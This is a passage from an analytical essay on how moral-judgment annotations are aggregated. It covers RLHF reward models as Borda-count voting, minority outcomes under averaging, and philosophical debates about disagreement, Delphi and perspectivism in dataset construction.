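Adding up the benefits favours the second proposal, and multiplying them favours the third. When the two rules favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product. But they were judging how to divide benefits fairly, which is a different moral question from whether an act is wrong. Their preference also depended on having a middle option, whereas one camp has to lose when the only choices are "delete" and "keep".

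### More people or more repeats?

Researchers pay for each answer, so repeating a question means asking fewer people. Suppose a researcher can afford 12 ratings per item, and the standard deviations are the same as before.

| Plan | Typical error in the item's average | Typical error in one person's settled rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, once each | 6.8 | 15.0 |
| 6 people, twice each | 8.5 | 10.6 |
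| 3 people, four times each | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 person, 12 times | 18.5 | 4.3 |

For estimating the average, asking a new person is always more useful than asking the same person again, because the new answer dilutes individual leanings and views as well as noise. Repeating the question is more useful for checking whether a particular dissenter means their answer. Asking each person only once gives the best average but provides no way to separate views from noise.

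A reasonable compromise is to ask many people once and repeat the question on a small sample of items, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did with 96 comments in their study of sexism. The repeated answers show roughly how large the noise is, and researchers can use that estimate to set the weight for partial pooling across the whole dataset. But they can't show which answers on the other items were slips.

Researchers also have to choose between more items and more answers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to test which plans give reproducible comparisons between two AI models. For the same total number of answers, fewer items with as many as 100 answers each could give more reproducible results than many items with a few answers each.

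In a similar analysis, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used two datasets related to moral judgment: DICES, which covers the safety of chatbot conversations, and the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected in 21 countries. Measures that depend on the spread of answers could reach statistical significance with 1,000 answers in total, but they needed 40 to 100 answers per item. That leaves only 10 to 25 items, which may be enough to compare two models but can't cover a wide range of moral questions.

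It might help to spend more of the annotation budget on contested items, which need more annotators than easy ones. Researchers would have to predict which items are contested before collecting the labels. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between the variation in ratings that models predicted and the actual variation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. The models also underestimated the variation on the most divisive items, where extra annotators would be most useful.

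### Averaging the Moral Machine's voters

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors for moral judgments about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people to design a method for automating such decisions. The method describes each person by a list of weights on factors such as the number of lives lost and whether the victims are passengers. It then averages everyone's weights, uses the averages to score each outcome, and picks the higher-scoring one. Each person contributed only about 14 choices, so their weights must be rough, and averaging them removes a good deal of noise.

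Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what the same averaging does to a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical views, and asked how often the averaged weights side with the smaller group when the groups disagree. If we treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one, the answer is a ratio of two angles:

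$$\text{minority's share of disputes} = \frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

Suppose the minority is 40 percent of the population and its arrow is at a right angle to the majority's, so the two groups disagree on half of all choices. The average then points about 34 degrees away from the majority's arrow. That is about 37 percent of the 90 degrees between the groups, slightly less than the minority's share of the population.

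| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 18% |
| Half | 37% | 16% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 12% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' disagreement deepens. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the arrows mostly cancel, and what remains of the average points the majority's way. The method still gives the minority more than a separate vote on each dilemma would, because in this two-group model the majority would win every such vote.

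The minority does worse if people can misstate their views. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction until the average matches what it really wants. In any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Such an equilibrium may not exist if the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed. For a 40 percent minority, one exists only if the groups disagree on fewer than about 77 percent of choices.

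Visitors to the Moral Machine judged dilemmas one at a time and had little reason to answer strategically, so the findings about honest answers matter more for ordinary annotation. Exaggeration is a bigger worry when people know their answers will set a policy. The two-group model is also very simple. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain if people within each group differed, but they did not test this on the Moral Machine data.

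They also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. This makes exaggeration pointless, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another alternative, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preferences. A 40 percent minority then gets its way 40 percent of the time, and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have found this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. That objection seems strongest if a single draw governs every car on the road. With a new draw for each decision, each group would get its way roughly in proportion to its size over time, although two identical emergencies could end differently.

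### How reward models combine preferences

Companies train chatbots on a similar mixture of views. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers pool these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

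$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This formula has no term for the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

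*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the answer that wins most often overall must have the highest score.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A.

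| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B ranks first, although most annotators prefer A to B. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores imply that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do.

This result serves the minority better than a vote would. A is the last choice of 40 percent of annotators, while everyone puts B first or second. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. That seemingly minor cleaning step changes the voting rule to Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head victories,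 and A then ranks first.

B's victory also depends on C being in the data. Without C, 60 percent prefer A to B and A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicates. Chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases in the data can change the scores even though nobody's opinion has changed. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but researchers then have to decide what counts as close.

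Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling works well when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value to people. Slips may nearly meet this condition, but patterned dissent does not.

In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. If 80 percent of users lose one point each from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 20 points each, mentioning it gains 3.2 points per user on average but loses four out of five comparisons.

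Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, tasks related to moral judgment. The model had no information about which instruction an annotator had followed. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores when the two sets of labels were mixed, compared with 89 percent for the helpfulness labels alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels. The method can therefore detect hidden context. But the researchers define hidden context to include both differences between annotators and one annotator's inconsistency, so a wide range of scores could come from either.

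### Later work on pooled preferences

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly pooled training can serve a model's users. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained model delivers. Distortion depends on $\beta$, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With $\beta = 5$, someone who sees the largest possible difference in value between two answers picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time.

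If each person makes only one comparison, every training method then has a distortion of at least 2.5 for some population, so it delivers 40 percent or less of the best possible average. This happens because strong and moderate preferences produce nearly the same choices, so comparisons reveal little about how much people care. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the minimum for any method, and it can be far worse when training keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers usually do.

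An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, so recruiting more people may not produce a clear winner.

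A model can satisfy people well on average and still never give a minority the answer it prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where people are split almost evenly between two answers. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, both RLHF and Nash learning make it give the slightly more popular answer every time. The methods differ in the 60/40 example with three answers.

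| Method | What the chatbot says |
|---|---|
| RLHF on pooled comparisons | B every time |
| RLHF after a majority vote on each pair | A every time |
| Nash learning | A every time |
| Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

Only random dictatorship reproduces the division between the camps, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives annotators no reason to misreport their preferences. But Kim and colleagues show that no method can reproduce that division from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common instead, every comparison still splits 50/50, but B is the favourite of a third of the population. Kim and colleagues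 therefore estimate the range of camp sizes that could have produced the data, and train a model that gives each camp's favourite answer at least some weight in proportion to the camp's size.

More answers from each person would help here too. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is.

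Existing datasets often lack this information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM, a large collection of feedback on chatbots, has only one participant per conversation, and that HelpSteer2, another such collection, doesn't identify its annotators. In a third, MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts compared each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, so for about half the pairs, the experts' "majority" label depends on how researchers break ties.

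*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and using a different procedure for each. Developers could then pool answers about whether a chatbot got its facts right, where dissent is more likely to be error, and handle contested values in some other way. The proposal does not specify how much weight each dimension should get when they conflict.

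## Does treating dissent as error erase legitimate moral disagreement?

To pool answers about facts and handle contested values separately, developers need to be able to tell which dissenting answers are errors. An answer can be an error only relative to what it was supposed to get right. A moral label could be meant to match the moral truth, what a community believes, or a decision that people can accept despite disagreeing.

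Suppose Ruth has promised to tell her friend Tom whatever readers say about his first novel. One reader's comments are cruel, and Ruth keeps them to herself to spare Tom's feelings. Three of five annotators call this wrong and two call it acceptable, so the gold label is "wrong".

| Target | What the gold label "wrong" would mean | What the two dissenting answers would be |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Ruth acted wrongly | Mistakes if she did, correct if she didn't |
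| A community's beliefs | Most people in the community think she acted wrongly | Evidence of what the rest of the community thinks |
| An acceptable decision | People can live with a rule against what she did | Objections that the rule has to answer |

What a model is said to predict can change within a single project. Jiang and colleagues at first called Delphi's predictions correct, but later said instead that the predictions match crowd workers' labels. This changed their claim from one about moral truth to one about what people believe.

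### Whose judgments count as evidence of moral truth?

A researcher seeking the moral truth needs a reason to trust some judgments more than others. The American philosopher John Rawls offered one in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls wanted reasonable principles for settling conflicts between people's interests, and he started by asking whose judgments they should fit.

Rawls's "competent" judges need only ordinary intelligence, general knowledge and the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also imagine everyone's interests as if they were their own. Rawls deliberately did not define competence by what the judges conclude. He hoped to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' answers agree with them, which would prove nothing if he had picked the judges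 for accepting those principles.

Even a competent judge's answer counts only if it is a "considered judgment". The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from it and must feel certain of it. The case must be a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one, and everyone concerned must have had a chance to speak. The judge may rely on an everyday rule such as "promises ought to be kept", but not on a systematic moral theory. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.

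Under this last test, if a third of competent judges decided one way, a third the opposite way and the rest didn't know, Rawls would count none of their judgments. So even if Ruth's five annotators were all competent, their split would disqualify the majority's answers along with the minority's. A minority answer that an annotator would repeat every month is still not "stable" in Rawls's sense, because other competent judges disagree.

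Hendrycks and colleagues also dropped contested items when they built ETHICS, but Rawls then wanted to find principles that would reproduce the remaining judgments case by case. Jiang and colleagues explain that a theorist could then extend those principles to new situations, perhaps including Ruth's. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends the restriction to agreed judgments, arguing that any justification in ethics has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. But Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, finds the outcome more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

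Jiang and colleagues present Rawls's paper as a forerunner of Delphi. They describe his method as asking various people about many situations and looking for common patterns, which leaves out most of his tests for which judgments count. Delphi's training data include crowd workers' judgments of invented situations, some described in only a few words, and the workers had no chance to hear everybody's side. Rawls would not have counted many of these judgments, whether they came from a majority or a minority.

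### Should disagreement make people less confident?

Suppose two of the annotators respect each other's moral judgment and discover they disagree about Ruth. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to answer a question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the "equal weight view", which says you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Under Elga's rule, which the philosopher Sherman quotes, your confidence that you are right after learning of a disagreement should match how likely you would have thought it beforehand that you would be right in a disagreement like this.

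For a question with two possible answers, the rule is easy to calculate. If you are right with probability $p$, the other person is right with probability $q$, and your errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{you are right} \mid \text{you disagree}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

On the equal weight view, two people who are each right 70 percent of the time should both drop to 50 percent confidence when they disagree. If one of them is instead right 90 percent of the time, the other should drop to 21 percent. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a three-to-two majority of 70-percent judges is no more reliable than one of them, so Ruth's two dissenters should be only 30 percent confident in their answer and the majority only 70 percent confident in theirs. The dissenters therefore have reason to doubt themselves, but researchers don't have reason to record the dissenting answer as certainly wrong.

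Elga argues that rejecting the view would have an absurd result, because you could conclude that you are a better judge than your peer simply by counting your disagreements and assuming that they made most of the mistakes. David Christensen, who also thinks that people should move towards their peers' opinions, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become less sure of their answers.

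David Enoch objects in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that people can't treat themselves as one more measuring instrument. If someone thinks about Ruth's case and concludes that she acted wrongly, that conclusion is some reason to think anyone who disagrees has made a mistake. The restaurant example is also unusually favourable to Elga and Christensen, because the friends can compare their records on past sums and check this one with a calculator. Annotators have no such record for moral questions.

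Elga denies that the equal weight view would force people to suspend judgment on almost everything interesting. People on opposite sides of an issue such as abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so they may not regard each other as peers. This limits how much confidence they have to give up. But if I decide whether you are my peer partly by your moral views, I am doing what Rawls avoided when he refused to choose judges by their conclusions.

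Disagreement is also weak evidence about whether a correct answer exists. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch concludes that arguments based on moral disagreement itself have almost no weight against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Perspectivists sometimes conflate disagreement with the lack of a correct answer. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of which values social media posts express (a task related to moral judgment), defends perspectivism partly on the ground that these labels have no single correct answer "that everyone agrees with", but an answer can be correct even if people disagree about it.

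### Recording beliefs or enforcing a rule

A researcher can find out what a community thinks about Ruth without knowing who is right. The two dissenters made no error if they read the story properly and reported their own views. The researcher could still err by treating five annotators as a fair sample of the community, or by reporting that everyone thinks Ruth acted wrongly.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation works like a survey and encourages annotators to give their own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, the researcher sets out one view in detailed guidelines, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

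Suppose the guidelines say that breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would put someone in danger. By that rule, the annotators who call Ruth's conduct acceptable have made an error, because hurt feelings are not a danger, but they may still be right about Ruth. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive annotation as a call to action, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear or incomplete. If several annotators have trouble labeling cruel comments, the researcher may need to add a clause about them.

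Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, a task related to moral judgment.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
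| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines nearly eliminated the disagreement. This shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but a bad rule could probably have produced high agreement too. The group given a short definition is more worrying for existing datasets, because its members agreed no more than people giving personal opinions, even though they were told to apply criteria. A researcher who took a majority vote after using such a definition would be treating differences of opinion as failures to follow a rule that nobody had properly explained.

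The wording of the question can also change the answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. They were less likely to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features, possibly because they were thinking about the penalty. A researcher therefore can't safely ask annotators whether someone broke a promise and treat every "yes" as a judgment that the person acted wrongly.

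### Decisions that people can accept

Ruth and Tom's writing group may need a rule about passing on readers' comments, even if its members never agree about Ruth. Rawls took up a much larger version of this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how free and equal citizens with incompatible moral and religious views can share fair and stable institutions. He argued that people can keep disagreeing without being selfish, prejudiced or stupid, and called the reasons the "burdens of judgment". All six have some bearing on Ruth's case:

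- The evidence can be complex and conflicting. Nobody knows how much the comments would hurt Tom or whether they would improve his next book.
- People who agree on what matters can give it different weight. Both sides may value honesty and kindness but rank them differently.
- Moral concepts are vague at the edges. A promise to pass on "whatever readers say" may or may not cover insults.
- People's experiences affect their judgment. Someone whose friends once hid bad news from them may be harder on Ruth.
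- Different kinds of moral consideration can support each side, and comparing them is hard. Ruth owes Tom what she promised, but she also has reason not to hurt him.
- No institution can make room for every value. A writing group can't guarantee complete candour and also protect its members from cruelty.

This explains why sincere, careful people might not agree on an answer to the question about Ruth, but it doesn't imply that the question has no correct answer. Rawls had changed his emphasis since 1951, when he disqualified judgments on which competent judges disagreed. He now expected lasting disagreement wherever people are free to think for themselves, and concluded that reasonable citizens should not use state power to impose their whole moral outlook on one another. He was writing about constitutions and basic justice, so applying the idea to datasets is only an analogy.

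When the target is an acceptable decision, the members who would excuse Ruth aren't mistaken. Their dissent shows that a strict rule would need a justification they could accept, or that a better rule may exist. For example, the group could let each writer decide in advance whether to receive harsh comments. Members on both sides could accept that, but the group would not have found this option by voting on whether Ruth acted wrongly.

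Fleisig and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots. An annotator who prefers answers that don't discriminate and one who prefers concise answers may disagree about two particular answers, but a third could satisfy them both. Somebody still has to decide whose acceptance matters, as with choosing a jury. Rawls's own test is a moral one, since he counted only "reasonable" people, roughly those who will propose fair terms and keep to them if others do.

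### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, accuse Delphi's creators of confusing a description of people's beliefs with a verdict on what is right. Delphi was trained on crowd workers' judgments, which are evidence of what people believe. But the answer "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever Delphi's creators intended.

Talat and colleagues also reject averaging people's judgments to reach moral verdicts. A crowd can guess the weight of an ox or the number of marbles in a jar and then check the answer, but they call it a category error to treat morality in the same way. A moral realist could reply that a question may have a correct answer even if nobody can measure it. Another example from Talat and colleagues is harder to answer, because even a realist has to admit that a majority can be wrong. In some parts of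 Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the prejudice.

Talat and colleagues also argue that ethics depends on people being able to contest accepted views. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and dissent helped to change that. A model trained on the judgments of one period gives people no way to contest its answers. It is also unclear who is responsible for those answers, since the crowd workers who supplied the judgments never saw the new question and the model itself cannot be held responsible.

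Jiang and colleagues reply that "people think abandoning babies is bad" is a different statement from "abandoning babies is bad", and that they set out to model only the first kind. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi reported, as a survey might, that 60 percent of American crowd workers think Ruth acted wrongly. Instead, it gives a verdict without a percentage or a population. Jiang and colleagues do warn users not to treat Delphi as a moral authority, but they also describe the majority-vote answers in their test set as a "prescriptive" constraint, which concedes part of the criticism.

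The two sides also disagree about conflicting training data. Talat and colleagues argue that a survey can record contradictory judgments, but a system that tells people what to do should not contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that a consistent theory can start from inconsistent intuitions. Moral philosophers often work this way, using reflective equilibrium to adjust principles and judgments to each other until they agree.

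That is a good reply to the general argument but a weak defense of Delphi, which, as its creators acknowledge, doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require. Delphi learns which answers are statistically dominant, and nothing in that process determines which of two conflicting intuitions to give up. It called genocide "wrong" but said it was "okay" if it creates jobs. The second answer is an error on all three targets, because it is false, hardly anybody believes it, and nobody should have to accept it.

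### Does perspectivism have to keep every answer?

Jiang and colleagues also point out that no system can represent every viewpoint. They tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits slavery and so excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery. Perspectivists face the same difficulty. A sixth annotator might also call Ruth's conduct acceptable, but only because Tom is Roma and the annotator thinks promises to Roma people don't count. The dataset would store the same label for this person as for the two who thought Ruth was being kind.

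In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish weak perspectivism from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item but may then combine them into one, even by majority vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training or testing. Neither version implies that every label is correct, and Cabitza and colleagues list human fallibility among the reasons that annotators differ. But anyone who keeps all the labels also keeps the careless, misinformed and bigoted ones, unless they remove those another way.

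Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, think it will have limited use until researchers can control quality without discarding disagreement. They cite interviews in which people who build datasets could not tell minority opinions from noise. They also criticise perspectivists for not stating the limits of acceptable disagreement. Someone might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Limits are much harder to set for social norms, and if researchers don't set them openly, the limits may default to majority opinion and be difficult to identify or challenge.

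Recording everyone's opinion also doesn't settle what to do. If 60 percent of people think Ruth acted wrongly, a chatbot advising someone in her position could repeat the majority's answer, report the split or explain the reasons on each side. The percentage doesn't show which of these is best. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to say whether they think a question has a correct answer and whose perspectives should take priority. Developers who gave each user a chatbot that shares their views would still have to decide when that is appropriate, because it could reinforce misinformation the user already believes.

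Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A sincere label shows what an annotator believed, but the belief may still be false. This is a fair criticism of slogans such as "truth is a lie", and of anyone who concludes that the same act was both right and wrong because sincere people disagreed about it. It has less force against researchers who keep the labels as a record of beliefs, since the labels only need to be sincere for that purpose.

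Valette is more persuasive about working conditions. Annotation is usually repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and keeping everybody's labels doesn't change that. Some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from the strain of the work. Valette recommends slower, more reflective judgments, which would bring annotation closer to Rawls's conditions. Valette also recommends more use of statistical tools for analysing texts, but these seem less useful for a case like Ruth's, where annotators can agree on everything the story says and still disagree about what she should have done.

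### Which filters already take a moral side?

The most neutral way to remove bad answers is to ask people the same question again, because this compares each person's answer only with their own earlier one. Fleisig and colleagues recommend it to reduce spam without discarding minority opinions. But it would miss the sixth annotator, whose prejudice is consistent, and it would also remove people who find Ruth's case very close or have changed their minds for a good reason. Removing those people would make opinion look more sharply divided than it is.

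Researchers can also test whether annotators understood the item. Asking whether Ruth promised to pass on every comment doesn't favor any moral view, because the answer is in the story. Fleisig and colleagues describe another method, which is to include control items on which researchers are willing to assume that nobody could reasonably disagree. On a moral task, the expected answer to a control item is usually a moral judgment. Rejecting annotators who think it's fine to kick a dog for fun assumes that a dog's pain matters. Few people would object to that, but with more controversial control items, researchers would remove dissenters before the real task began.

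A check for factual mistakes works best if researchers correct the mistake and repeat the question. An annotator might excuse Ruth because they wrongly believe Tom released her from the promise. Once corrected, they may change their answer or keep it for another reason, and the researcher learns more from either answer than from deleting the label. Smyth argues that ignorance explains less moral disagreement than people often suppose, which suggests that much dissent would remain after this check.

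But researchers can take a moral side when they decide which facts annotators must know. Whether Tom would ever find out matters a great deal to someone who judges actions by their consequences, but much less to someone who thinks Ruth was bound by her promise regardless. A researcher who disqualified annotators for overlooking that fact would favour the first view.

Asking for reasons would separate the sixth annotator from the two who thought Ruth was being kind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label. In prescriptive annotation, this helps show whether a dissenter misread the rule or found a gap in it. It works less well for personal moral views, because researchers would have to list the permitted reasons in advance. Requiring written explanations would also favour articulate people. Rawls expected competent judges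 to look for reasons, but he did not require them to state any for a considered judgment.

Rejecting a label because its reason is bad usually requires a moral premise. A researcher who excludes the sixth annotator on this ground has to hold that a promise to a Roma person is as binding as any other. That premise is easy to defend, and Rawls required something close to it when he asked judges to treat everyone's interests as their own. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that researchers publish such limits and their reasons for discarding data, so that others can challenge them.

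Whether to exclude the label depends on what the labels are used for. A survey of what a community believes has to keep it, because deleting it would make the community look more tolerant than it is. A company deciding what its chatbot should advise can leave it out, but the reason for doing so doesn't justify dismissing the two annotators who thought Ruth was being kind.
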